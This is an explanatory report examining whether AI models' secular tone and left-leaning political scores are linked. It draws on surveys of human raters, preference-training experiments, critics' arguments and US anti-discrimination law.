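More recently, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), reports that people, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people perceived the answers as more neutral. The study supports the finding of a political lean with newer models and ordinary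 users, but it doesn't repeat OpinionQA's comparison by religion.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) cites two studies in which GPT models answered moral and World Values Survey questions more like people in Western countries than people elsewhere. Western countries are, on average, both more secular and more self-expressive than most others, so this resemblance also doesn't show whether a model has picked up one trait separately from the other.

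### What a shared lean can show

The models' average lean doesn't determine whether their secular and left-wing scores are correlated. Correlation depends on how far each model's scores are from the group averages, so adding three points to every model's secular score would make the whole group look more secular without changing the correlation. Twenty-five models could all be secular and left-wing even if the most secular of them was no further left than the least secular. The Economist's charts are good evidence that someone who opens a popular chatbot will probably get a model that scores as secular and left of centre, but that alone doesn't show whether the two scores rise together.

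The clustering also makes a real correlation harder to find. When nearly all models sit in one corner of a chart, the differences between them are small, and random variation in their answers obscures more of the pattern. A wider range of models, including devout and right-wing ones, might show a stronger link. The low correlations in Sakhawat and colleagues' data therefore do not prove that models' economic and cultural views are independent.

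The models aren't independent of one another either. Fifteen of Sakhawat and colleagues' 26 came from OpenAI, Meta or Google. If eight OpenAI models share a tendency because of the company's training methods, they are closer to one observation than eight. Developers also train on much of the same public text, and The Decoder suggests that Grok may have learned from other chatbots' outputs. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* finds that American values persist even in Chinese models, and Tunguz describes GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 as near-twins on The Economist's map. *AI Bias*, however, finds meaningful variation among GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama on World Values Survey questions.

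Running each model many times doesn't solve this problem. Sakhawat and colleagues compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The closed models averaged 4.5 on progressivism and the open ones 2.6. They calculated that a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10²⁴ trials, but they counted 110 test results in each group as separate observations when each group contained at most 13 models. Repeated runs can show that a given model's score is stable, but not that the next company's model will follow the same pattern.

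The same training could make models both more secular and more left-wing even if those views had no connection inside the models. Sakhawat and colleagues compared two Llama 3 models before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. On SapplyValues, the larger model moved 4 points on economics, from right of centre to left of centre, and about 6 points on culture, from conservative to progressive. The smaller model moved 1 point to the left and about 2 points towards progressivism. With two models from one family, we can't tell whether one shift caused the other or the training examples contained both views.

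Cases where the scores move separately are more informative, because a single one disproves the claim that they must move together. Grok's 2025 updates are one such case for economic and social views, since they moved the two in opposite directions within one model. For religion and politics, the closest example is the pair of DeepSeek models at opposite ends of the traditional-secular axis, but that axis measures more than religion, so the gap between them may not be mainly about God.

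## Are the people who rate AI answers secular, left-wing or both?

Critics who call AI models secular and left-wing often blame the people who rate the models' answers. In the 2010s, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where researchers recruited many raters, were more liberal than other Americans and much less religious. Researchers have published the politics of some later raters, but seldom their religion. Raters probably explain only part of a model's skew, because they can choose only among the answers the model gives them.

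### Mechanical Turk in the 2010s

*The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples*, by Levay, Freese and Druckman, compares MTurk workers with the US public most fully. In June 2013, the researchers paid about 2,000 workers in the United States $2.50 each to answer a long survey. Its questions came word for word from the 2012 American National Election Studies, which 3,860 people had answered online. The researchers weighted the election study's answers to represent the country.

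| | MTurk workers, 2013 | US public, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Atheist | 23.7% | 4.1% |
| Agnostic | 20.7% | 5.5% |
| Attends religious services | 29.4% | 54.9% |
| Liberal, including slightly liberal | 58.4% | 26.8% |
| Democrat | 46.1% | 36.1% |
| Republican | 14.6% | 29.4% |

Respondents could choose more than one religious label, so the first two rows may overlap. Levay and colleagues put the combined share of atheists and agnostics at over 40 percent of the workers, against 10 percent of the public. (In their text they also give slightly different national figures for politics: 38.1 percent Democratic, 27.6 percent Republican and 27.8 percent liberal. The figures above come from their tables.)

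These workers were both more secular and more left-leaning than the public, but the size of the skew depended heavily on the measure. Atheists and agnostics were over four times as common among them as in the public, liberals about twice as common, and Democrats only 1.3 times as common. The gap also varied by policy. The workers' average support for same-sex marriage was higher than the public's by a quarter of the scale, while the difference was about 7 percent of the scale on whether the government should guarantee jobs and incomes.

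The workers were also younger than the public, with an average age of 32 compared with 47, and young Americans are less religious. Their age accounts for only part of the gap. When Levay and colleagues controlled for age, sex, race, income and education, the gap in atheism shrank from 19 points to 12, and the gap in agnosticism from 15 to 12.

*The (Non) Religion of Mechanical Turk Workers* compares five MTurk samples with a national survey from 2012 and also finds too many secular people and too few Catholics and evangelical Protestants in the samples. *Who is Mturk?* (Burnham, Piedmont and Le, 2018) examines three samples totaling 1,707 Americans. The workers were close to the national population on gender and race, but 38.3 percent were atheists or agnostics. A pool can therefore look representative on the traits researchers usually check and still have a large religious skew.

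Online workers are not necessarily this secular. Researchers compared MTurk with Prime Panels, a service that combines several market-research panels, and found that the Prime Panels group was much more typical. About 17 percent of its participants were atheists or agnostics, compared with 39 percent on MTurk and 13 percent in a national survey. Democrats made up 34 percent of the Prime Panels group, 44 percent of the MTurk group and 33 percent of the national sample.

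Those Prime Panels figures cover only people who passed a short vocabulary test, which the researchers used to remove careless participants. Those who failed were more religious, and only 7 percent were atheists or agnostics. They were slightly more likely to call themselves liberal (37 percent, compared with 31 percent of those who passed), though a difference that small could be due to chance. So the test made the pool more secular without making it more liberal. Some of those who failed probably answered the religion questions carelessly too, which makes their figures less reliable. Still, such tests are routine in rating work, and a company that uses one could change the religious make-up of its pool without noticing.

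### Balancing a pool by politics

Suppose a developer recruited a pool like the one in 2013 and weighted it to match the public's party balance. To give the weighting its best chance of fixing the religious skew as well, assume that 40 percent of the pool are atheists or agnostics and that all of them are Democrats. Democrats are 46.1 percent of the pool but 36.1 percent of the public, so each one now counts as 36.1 / 46.1, or 0.78 of a person. The atheist and agnostic share becomes

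40% × 36.1 / 46.1 = 31%,

which is still about three times the national share. In reality some of these people would be independents or Republicans. Weighting reduces their influence less or even increases it, so the true figure would be higher than 31 percent.

Weighting by ideology works better because the pool has a larger surplus of liberals. If every atheist and agnostic is a liberal, the share becomes 40% × 26.8 / 58.4, or 18 percent. That is still nearly double the national figure. (With the national shares in Levay and colleagues' text, the two results would be 33 and 19 percent.)

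Weighting by religion wouldn't correct the political skew either. If all the atheists and agnostics are liberals, as assumed before, then the other 60 of every 100 workers include 18.4 liberals, or 31 percent. After weighting, atheists and agnostics make up 10 percent of the pool and everyone else 90 percent, so liberals make up 10 + (0.31 × 90), or about 38 percent, compared with 27 percent of the public. A developer could weight by religion and politics together, but only if it had asked its raters about both.

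An excess of atheists among the raters might still matter after correcting for their politics. Levay and colleagues' regressions help show whether it would, because they compare atheists and agnostics with other people of the same party, ideology and demographic traits. The table converts the policy questions so that a positive number always means a more liberal answer.

| Question | Length of scale | Atheists | Agnostics |
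|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion should be legal | 1 to 4 | +0.47 | +0.36 |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | 1 to 3 | +0.19 | +0.22 |
| Government rather than private health insurance | 1 to 7 | +0.38 | +0.20 |
| Government should guarantee jobs and incomes | 1 to 7 | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| Government should provide more services | 1 to 7 | +0.04 | −0.08 |

Atheists were clearly more permissive on abortion and same-sex marriage than religious people with the same politics. On economics, they were more supportive of government health insurance but less supportive of guaranteed jobs. The differences for agnostics on jobs, and for both groups on government services, were small enough to be due to chance. A pool of raters balanced by politics but not by religion would therefore be skewed mainly on moral questions.

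That skew would be small on average. In the pool weighted by party, atheists and agnostics exceed their national share by 21 percentage points. If each scores about 0.4 higher than a comparable believer on a four-point abortion scale, this excess would raise the pool's average by less than 0.1.

### Who rates AI answers now?

These surveys are too old to describe the people who rate answers for current chatbots, and many of the workers surveyed never rated a chatbot. Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta, is more recent. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that a data-labelling company paid 3,603 people in five countries $28 to $90 an hour during 2025 to choose between AI answers. The raters also reported their political orientation.

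| Country | Left | Centre | Right | No position given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33% | 25% | 17% | 26% |
| Brazil | 36% | 16% | 20% | 28% |
| France | 26% | 16% | 16% | 42% |
| Italy | 27% | 15% | 9% | 49% |
| India | 18% | 27% | 18% | 37% |

The raters leaned left in every country except India, where left and right were almost equal. In the United States, left-wing raters outnumbered right-wing raters by about two to one. At least 77 percent of the American raters had completed a degree or other post-secondary qualification.

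Meta then selected a smaller group in each country that was balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The targets for age and gender came from the country's users of generative AI, not its whole population. Among the Americans, the political skew was slightly larger in the balanced group, with 34 percent on the left and 15 percent on the right.

Zhang and colleagues report no figures on the raters' religion. Brazil and India are far more religious than France, so the Brazilian raters could well be devout and left-leaning rather than secular and left-wing. But their country isn't safe evidence of this. The company required some English even of raters who worked in Portuguese or Hindi, and 74 percent of the Indian raters were under 35. People with those traits may be less religious than their neighbours. Similarly, a developer that sends rating work to contractors in a religious country such as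 Kenya or the Philippines may get more devout raters than it would in California, but it would have to ask them about their religion to find out.

Meta tried unusually hard to recruit a varied group. Zhang and colleagues contrast its dataset with one Anthropic released in 2022, which contains about 169,000 comparisons from 115 people. Most of those comparisons came from 28 people. Each person is 3.6 percent of a group that size, so hiring two more churchgoers would noticeably change its religious make-up. Anthropic's dataset also doesn't show who made which choice, so outsiders can't check whether religious and non-religious raters chose differently.

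Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, mention several hate-speech datasets whose creators deliberately chose liberal raters, apparently because they wanted people who would recognise prejudice. Since the raters were selected for ideology, this is good evidence of a political skew in those datasets but not direct evidence of a religious one.

The companies behind the leading chatbots rarely publish the politics of the people who rate their answers, let alone their religion. Claims that these raters are "godless" or that they are typical of the public are therefore mostly guesses.

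### Do traditional and conservative raters object to the same things?

A rater's beliefs matter to a model only if they change the ratings. Sap and colleagues tested this for offensive language, which raters label so that developers can train filters to detect it. They measured politics and traditionalism separately. For traditionalism, they asked how important four principles were in a person's life: obedience and duty, self-discipline, respect for parents and elders, and tradition. None of the four mentions religion or sexuality, so the scale covers only part of moral traditionalism.

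In the first of two studies, 641 American MTurk workers rated 15 posts. Five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group, five expressed prejudice against Black people, and five were harmless posts in African American English. The workers' traditionalism and conservative politics overlapped substantially, with a correlation of 0.53, but each accounted for only 28 percent of the variance in the other.

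The two traits also predicted different ratings. Sap and colleagues give the correlation of each trait with how offensive a worker found the posts. From these one can calculate what remains after controlling for the other trait, with the standard formula

partial correlation = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²)),

where a is the trait's own correlation with the ratings, b is the other trait's correlation with the ratings, and c is the correlation between the traits, here 0.53.

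| Posts | Trait | Correlation with finding them offensive | After controlling for the other trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | Traditionalism | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Swearing | Conservative politics | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Anti-Black | Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Anti-Black | Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.32 |

Traditional workers were more offended by swearing, and once we account for traditionalism, their politics made almost no difference. Conservative workers were less offended by the anti-Black posts, and traditionalism made no difference to their ratings of those posts. If a developer replaced liberal raters with conservative ones who were equally traditional, we would expect milder ratings of racist posts but nearly the same ratings of swearing.

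These effects are modest. The largest correlation, −0.37, means politics accounted for 14 percent of the variance in ratings of the anti-Black posts. The other correlations correspond to 6 percent or less. The study used only five posts of each kind, so the results may depend partly on which posts were used.

The second study was closer to ordinary rating work, with 173 workers, 571 posts and about six ratings per post. Neither politics nor traditionalism significantly predicted how offensive workers found the anti-Black posts, although a question about racist beliefs did. Both traits were associated with finding posts in African American English more offensive, and to nearly the same degree. The study used only one question for each attitude, which makes real differences harder to detect. Still, the first study's clear separation between the two traits needs repeating before anyone relies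 on it.

Sap and colleagues also compared the workers' ratings with those of Perspective, a widely used automatic filter for toxic comments. For posts in African American English, Perspective's scores were somewhat closer to the racism ratings of the more traditional workers than to those of the less traditional ones. This is a small result from what the researchers call a pilot study, but it is evidence against the idea that such systems always rate posts as secular liberals would.

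Traits other than religion and politics also affect ratings. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Adjusting filters such as Perspective to individual people improved accuracy by 86 percent on average, which shows that people disagree a great deal about what is toxic.

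The MTurk workers of 2013 were on average 16 years younger than the public. If a rater pool like this flags more comments than the public would, the cause could be the raters' age or experience of harassment rather than their religion or politics. A researcher would have to control for those traits before attributing the difference to the raters' beliefs.

### Which answers do ordinary people choose?

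*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to record how people choose between answers, such as two pieces of advice about grief, along with details of the person choosing. This is quite a different task from labelling a rude comment. The dataset covers 1,500 English-speaking people from many countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses, and it concentrates on controversial and value-laden subjects. Each rating links to a detailed profile of the rater, so researchers can check whether different kinds of people prefer different answers.

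A comparison like this works only if the answers differ in the relevant way. If two answers are both secular, a devout rater and an atheist may both pick the clearer one, and their ratings will look the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a survey in which they controlled what people could choose, before building their own dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the same five countries, with samples matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region.

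Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to their mother. For most requests, the researchers had picked three answers to represent the two ends and the middle of one of the World Values Survey's axes. On the traditional-secular axis, for example, one answer was traditional, one secular and one balanced. The researchers illustrate this with an imagined person who is "struggling with a loss" and two replies, one about the support of faith and one about how healing takes time. The fourth answer was what Meta's Llama 3.3 model ordinarily wrote.

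The researchers scored each choice 0 for traditional, 0.5 for balanced and 1 for secular, then took each person's average. They scored the survival-self-expression axis the same way. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, with many on either side. The countries' results were surprisingly similar, given that India and Brazil are much more religious than France. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the requests were about everyday matters, whereas the original survey's questions are directly about God, abortion and national pride.

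If that is right, moving rating work to a more religious country might not make everyday answers much more traditional. It could matter more for questions about faith or sexual morality, which made up little of this survey. The researchers compared people by country rather than by their own religion, so the survey doesn't show whether devout people chose differently from less devout people in the same country.

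The main results leave out every case in which a person preferred Llama's ordinary answer. Americans chose it 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. When the researchers included these choices, people's preferences shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular values. So a representative group of raters might well push a model towards autonomy and tolerance without pushing it away from religion and tradition. People may also have chosen Llama's answer for its style, which would make the shift weaker evidence of their values.

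The models were much less varied than the people. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and used GPT-4o to label the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. They matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own about 80 to 84 percent of the time on the traditional-secular axis, which is accurate enough to show a broad pattern but not to rank models with similar scores.

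### How much of a model's skew can raters explain?

Raters usually choose among answers that a model has already written, so the gap between models and a representative public doesn't prove that developers hired the wrong raters. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four answers to the same request, the average model produced at least one traditional answer only 15 percent of the time. Even a strictly traditionalist rater would have no traditional answer to pick in the other 85 percent of cases.

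The researchers tested how much this matters by training two Llama models on the requests from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Instead of human raters, they used a GPT-4o judge that always favoured the more traditional answer, and they also ran the experiment with one that always favoured the more secular answer. Each judge acted like a pool of raters who all had the same strong preference, which no company could recruit. The researchers then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. A score of 50 percent means the training had no effect.

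| Source of the answers that the judge chose from | Trained towards traditional answers | Trained towards secular answers |
|---|---|---|
| One model, answering normally | 49–62% | 49–53% |
| 21 models, answering normally | 53–59% | 50–53% |
| One model told to write four answers with "diverse values" | 70–83% | 55–70% |

The ranges cover both Llama models and three training methods. Even a completely one-sided judge changed the models very little in either direction when it chose among their ordinary answers. The same judge had a much larger effect when the answers really differed. The models could evidently give traditional answers and learn to prefer them, but their ordinary answers were too similar for the judge's choices to change them much.

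In this experiment, judges who always preferred secular answers hardly made the models more secular either. This weakens the simple explanation that secular raters made the models secular. It also fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that ordinary preference training barely changed the stances of several small models.

The experiment can't show what raters did at earlier stages, though, because both Llama models had already been through Meta's own training. A model that has only learned to predict text probably writes more varied answers, which would give raters more to choose from. OpinionQA's comparison of older OpenAI models is consistent with this, since the ones trained on human feedback were closer to liberals than the text-only ones. But that comparison can't separate the raters' influence from that of the people who wrote example answers for the training.

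When opinion is closely divided, a modest skew among raters could also have a larger effect than the average difference between groups suggests. Imagine two answers to a grieving widow, one of which suggests prayer. Suppose 70 percent of religious raters and 30 percent of non-religious raters prefer that answer. Its overall support would be 54 percent in a pool that is 60 percent religious and 46 percent in a pool that is 40 percent religious. The pools differ by only 8 points, but training rewards the answer that raters tend to prefer, so the model would learn to mention prayer from the first pool and not to mention it from the second.

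However, companies often give raters detailed instructions. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their raters to follow their own opinions, because judging by outside rules is common in this kind of work. A devout rater told to reward clear, practical advice may mark down a long answer about scripture even if she likes it. AI models also do some of the judging now, following rules the developer wrote. In those cases, the developer's staff and the judging model may matter more than any contractor's beliefs.

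Training text is another possible cause, and it can strongly affect a model's answers. Talkie, the model trained only on pre-1931 writing, gave devout and patriotic answers. But modern training text also includes a great deal of religious writing, so it's less obvious why it would produce advice that leaves religion out. The example answers that models learn to imitate are a more likely cause. A model that has imitated thousands of tidy, practical replies will tend to produce more of them, and raters can't reward mentions of prayer if none of the answers they see include any.

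The make-up of rater pools is probably a minor cause of the secular tone of current models' everyday advice, and may have been a larger one earlier. Its effect on models' economic views is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues' experiment used only the two World Values Survey axes, so it can't show how far left-leaning raters would move a model on taxes or public spending. A pool like Meta's American one, with twice as many people on the left as on the right, could plausibly have some effect if the answers they rated took different sides.

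## What do critics get wrong when they treat the two as one?

Many critics of AI models complain only about religious skew or only about political skew. Those who combine the two often use evidence of one to prove the other, blame the wrong cause, or recommend a remedy that would fix only one. They also tend to forget religious people on the left. US civil rights law also distinguishes between the two, protecting religion in many settings where it does not protect party affiliation.

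### Separate complaints and combined ones

The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, published both complaints in 2026, in separate articles by different writers. The essayist John Mac Ghlionn discussed the finding that models seldom mention religion in everyday advice (Blaze Media, 2026). He objected to their "secular, generic answers" about death and forgiveness, but he named no party and made no claim about the models' politics. The technology reporter Zach Laidlaw described the Danish engineer's Political Compass scores without mentioning religion. A regular reader who saw both articles could easily conclude that AI is secular and left-wing, but neither writer made that combined claim.

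Mac Ghlionn also wrote only about religion in *The Digital Crucifixion of Christianity*, published in The American Spectator. When the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who shapes ChatGPT's morals, Altman talked about philosophers and ethicists. Mac Ghlionn complained that Altman never mentioned religion. The article proposed putting theologians on AI ethics boards, which a company could do without making its models any more conservative on taxes.

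Dennis Petri, director of the International Institute for Religious Freedom, objects to the partisan framing. In Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, he describes declining an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot. He accepts that existing models are widely thought to lean liberal. But anyone can tell a model to answer as a conservative, a Marxist or a medieval theologian, so he calls such a chatbot's worldview "a costume". He doesn't assume that believers are conservative, but he puts Gloo's faith-based chatbot in the same category as the conservative one because both tell users what they already believe.

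The journalist Michael Shellenberger explicitly joins the two claims in *Anti-Religious "Effective Altruism" Behind AI's Persistent And Pervasive Left-Wing Bias*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The title is true only if effective altruists are hostile to religion, they have influenced how companies train their models, and their hostility is the reason the models lean left.

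Shellenberger opens with Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced images of black Founding Fathers and racially diverse Nazi soldiers. As he explains, Google's system was adding diversity language to users' requests. This is a good example of a developer's rule distorting a model's output on race, but it isn't evidence either way about whether anyone at Google was hostile to religion.

### Evidence of one skew used to prove the other

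Mark Tapscott, a Christian journalist, expected religious bias to accompany political bias in chatbots. His PJ Media article *ChatGPT, Grok4 Pass New Testament Teachings Test With Perfect Scores* (2026) starts from a test in which the research group Just Facts put 100 questions to four chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini earned an A on questions designed to draw out right-wing falsehoods but only a C on those designed to draw out left-wing ones. Tapscott then asked ChatGPT and Grok five questions about the New Testament, such as whether it teaches that Jesus literally rose from the dead. He thought their answers would quickly reveal an "agnostic or atheistic bias", but to his surprise, both models answered directly and cited the relevant passages.

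The five questions couldn't rule out a religious skew because they were too easy. They concern what a text teaches rather than whether it is true, so a well-read atheist could answer all of them correctly. They also can't show whether an AI would leave out the New Testament unprompted, because each one mentions it. But Tapscott collected separate evidence about religion and reported a result he hadn't expected. He ended by worrying that someone might yet ruin AI with "leftist GIGO" (garbage in, garbage out), so he still expected any future distortion of Christian teaching to come from the left.

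*Apologist Dr. Alex McFarland Speaks at Summer Youth EQUIP Retreat*, an article on teenagers, AI and faith from the Christian radio station 98.3 FM The Word, connects the two more loosely. It cites a Washington Post test of chatbots, apparently the one on political arguments, and then quotes McFarland's warning that "the left" sees teenagers as ripe for "infiltration and brainwashing". Even if every chatbot argued for the left's position on every policy, that alone wouldn't show that chatbots draw teenagers away from God.

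An alleged left-wing bias can even favour a religion. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who writes the blog Why Evolution Is True, complained that a chatbot had answered questions about Islam and "grooming gangs", groups of men who sexually exploit girls, with caveats meant to clear the religion of blame. Whether or not he was right, he was accusing the chatbot of being both progressive and too kind to a faith. A developer trying to satisfy both Coyne and Mac Ghlionn would have to make the model more frank in criticising a religion while also giving religion a larger place in its answers.

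### Blaming the wrong cause

In his post on The Economist's charts, Coyne also reasoned from the models' answers to their makers. He concluded from the comparison with American voters that "progressives" make the models, and he later described the trainers as liberal academics. He thought the bias entered when trainers picked their favourite answers. His inference at least uses political evidence for a political conclusion, and he doesn't claim that the makers' unbelief caused the political lean.

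The explanation is still doubtful. Many raters are contractors or online workers rather than academics. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, even a completely one-sided judge hardly changed a model that wrote similar answers every time. The Economist article that Coyne quotes also names training text as a cause, with Talkie as its example. American academics did not build DeepSeek's models, one of which was the most secular on The Economist's map.

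Laidlaw blames "leftist organizations with leftist employees" and cites political donations by Altman to Kamala Harris and, reportedly, by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei to Joe Biden. Donations are reasonable evidence of an executive's partisanship, but they don't show what the company's raters preferred or what its training text contained. Laidlaw concedes that the bias could be a side effect of the source material. The donations are even weaker evidence of religious bias. Biden is a Catholic who regularly attends Mass, so giving to his campaign is unlikely to reflect a preference for nonreligious candidates.

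David Wingate, who led the omission study, has suggested causes that don't involve political parties. He told Deseret News (2026) that models may have learned a dislike of Jehovah's Witnesses from hostile comments on sites such as Reddit. In an interview with Sinai and Synapses, a project on religion and science, he said that early language models were badly prejudiced against Jews and Muslims, and that companies noticed and largely corrected this. He suspects that nobody did the same for Jehovah's Witnesses. He gives a similar explanation for the models' low ranking of atheism, saying that plenty of people write online that atheists have no morals.

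If Wingate is right, the same neglect harmed both a devout minority and people with no religion. A company staffed by militant atheists would presumably have noticed the harm to nonreligious people. Wingate is guessing, though, because the companies don't publish their training data, and he says he can't rule out that some of them actively suppressed religion.

### Remedies that fix only one problem

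Laidlaw recommends Grok to readers who want balanced or right-leaning answers. The scores he reports make this defensible as political advice. But a reader who chose Grok because other chatbots seemed too secular would get mixed results. Grok mentioned religion more often than its rivals, but BYU, where Wingate works, reports that it strongly favoured Catholics and Protestants and was biased against Jehovah's Witnesses, Bahá'ís and Hindus. A Hindu conservative might therefore find Grok's answers about taxes more agreeable but get worse answers about Hinduism.

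Grok's politics may not explain its mentions of religion either. Wingate said in the interview that Chinese and open-weight models performed "a little bit more like Grok" on the omission test. Other developers made those models, and most of those researchers have tested lean left politically.

An evangelical test gives similar evidence. The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark* ranked models on theological reliability, and to the testers' surprise, a version of China's DeepSeek R1 came first and Meta's Llama came last. DeepSeek's models usually score on the left in political tests. The comparison is rough because the versions differ between tests, but a Christian who chose a chatbot by its politics would probably have passed over the one these evangelicals rated most reliable.

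Making a model sound more religious may not help either. Mac Ghlionn describes an experiment in which the researcher Tim Hwang added "As a Christian" to prompts and examined the model's internal activity. The phrase had the same effect whether the question was about lying or a sofa. It made the model more likely to use religious terms such as "God" and "prayer" and absolute terms such as "always" and "never". Mac Ghlionn objects that mercy, humility and careful moral reasoning were missing. The experiment covered only one model, but it shows why a developer shouldn't treat a pious or dogmatic tone as proof of good religious advice.

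Wingate prefers a modest remedy, in which a model could give its usual advice on grief and then add a sentence offering to explore religious perspectives. The researchers say they want models to recognise when religion is relevant without assuming that a user wants it, according to Axios. Critics of political skew would need a different remedy, and Brookings argues against building in conservative values and calling them neutral.

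### Religious people on the left

Critics who use "left-wing" to mean "anti-religious" have trouble accounting for people who are religious and on the left. Joseph Backholm of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian advocacy group, excludes them by definition, saying that "modern progressivism is inherently secular" (quoted in McCarthy, 2025, in *Data*). He adds that people who try to be both religious and progressive end up with a God who demands nothing of them, which he considers the same as having no God.

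This definition classifies even a progressive who prays every day as secular, so no survey could count against the claim. Backholm may be entitled to that view as a theological judgment about what God demands, but it can't support a factual claim about who believes in God. It would also be useless for describing a pool of raters. If 30 of 100 raters were devout progressives, the definition would raise the share counted as secular by 30 percentage points without anyone changing their beliefs.

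McCarthy's figures also accidentally omit some believers. McCarthy writes that 29 percent of white Democrats and 75 percent of Black Democrats "believe in God". These are apparently the shares who believe with absolute certainty, since 41 percent of all Democrats gave that answer. A white Democrat who is fairly sure that God exists would not be counted as a believer.

Backholm recognises that many Black and Hispanic Democrats are religious, and he says that white secular voters and religious voters of colour support the same party for different reasons. That is a good argument against inferring a person's religion from their party. He expects the coalition to break up because he thinks those reasons are irreconcilable. The article notes that Black men's support for the Democratic presidential candidate fell from 82 percent in 2016 to 77 percent in 2024. Even so, more than three-quarters of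 these men still voted Democratic.

Advice on grief that never mentions a pastor leaves out the same thing for a Black Protestant who votes Democratic as for a Republican evangelical. A critic who calls the omission "left-wing" implies that the Democrat benefits from it, and so hides a real problem for religious Democrats.

Critics who equate religious skew with political skew can also overlook Muslims. Many American Muslims vote Democratic, and the critics who complain of godless AI often mean that it neglects Christianity. Brown describes Merchant's chatbot for Shia Muslims as meant to separate established sources from matters on which scholars disagree. A general model could lean right politically and still present one ruling on a disputed matter as binding on every Muslim.

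### Dismissing a religious complaint as partisan

Opponents make a related mistake when they treat worry about missing religion as a right-wing cause. *AI meets Christianity in Text With Jesus*, a post on the secular blog Roll to Disbelieve, places religious leaders' worries about AI in "the right-wing Christ-o-sphere". The blogger grants that these worries are valid, and the phrase may refer only to leaders who really are right-wing. It would be wrong as a general description of who worries about AI and faith. Brown's article on the omission study appeared in *Broadview*, a progressive Christian magazine. The Pagan news site The Wild Hunt also covered the study, in *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026), and its headline raised the issue of whether people should put such questions to AI at all.

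The same blogger makes a better objection in another Roll to Disbelieve post, arguing that religious leaders call AI biased simply because it doesn't turn to religion by default. Wingate replies in his interview that a secular, rationalist stance is principled but not neutral. Their disagreement about what a chatbot should offer someone who hasn't mentioned a faith is serious, and knowing which party either of them votes for wouldn't help settle it.

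Other critics read religious content itself as right-wing. In *Premier Christianity*, the British pastor John Stevens discussed a Bible Society study which found that AI leans towards evangelical theology, particularly the American kind. Stevens generally approves of evangelical theology, but he thinks American evangelicals have tied themselves uncritically to Donald Trump's MAGA movement. He therefore warns that AI may expose people to "narrow right-wing fundamentalism" and political conspiracy theories. This reverses Tapscott's inference, because Stevens predicts political content from a theological finding. A model's explanation of salvation by faith could match an American evangelical's exactly and contain nothing about immigration. To support the warning, someone would have to check the models' political answers as well.

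### Religion and party in American law

Calling discrimination religious rather than political can decide whether a person has a legal claim. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 workers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and it also protects people who have no religion. Other federal laws protect religion in housing and in places such as hotels and restaurants. None of these laws lists party affiliation, but the Constitution protects most government employees from dismissal over their party, and some states and cities protect political activity or affiliation.

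If a private company's AI tool for ranking job applicants marks down people who volunteer at a mosque, a rejected applicant may have a federal claim for religious discrimination. Applicants marked down for working on a Republican campaign usually have no such claim, because federal law generally allows private employers to discriminate by politics. A rejected mosque volunteer who describes the tool's bias as "left-wing" could therefore miss the religious discrimination claim.

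A political bias can still produce a religious one. Suppose a hiring tool rejected everyone who is or leans Republican, and the applicants resembled the people in Pew's survey. It would reject 70 percent of evangelical Protestants and at most 18 percent of atheists. Title VII covers some practices that harm one religious group more than others, even if the employer didn't intend it, so evangelicals might have a case. But the tool would reject at most 28 percent of applicants from historically Black Protestant churches. A court would therefore need evidence about the particular religious group, not just proof of a political lean.

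State AI laws have mostly followed the older distinction. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, as introduced in 2025, defined "political viewpoint discrimination" as deliberately limiting what people can express or receive because of their politics. The law the governor signed that June bans AI systems whose developers or users intend to discriminate unlawfully against protected classes. Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* lists race, colour, sex, religion and disability among those classes. Because the ban requires intent, it would not cover the kind of neglect Wingate suspects.

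Since October 2025, California's existing protections for workers and job applicants have explicitly covered discrimination by automated systems, according to Jewish World Review's *AI discrimination*, which lists religion among the traits that many states protect at work. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that Colorado, by contrast, replaced a 2024 law in May 2026 that would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law takes effect in January 2027 and, CFO Dive reports, drops every reference to such discrimination, though Colorado's ordinary civil rights laws remain in force.

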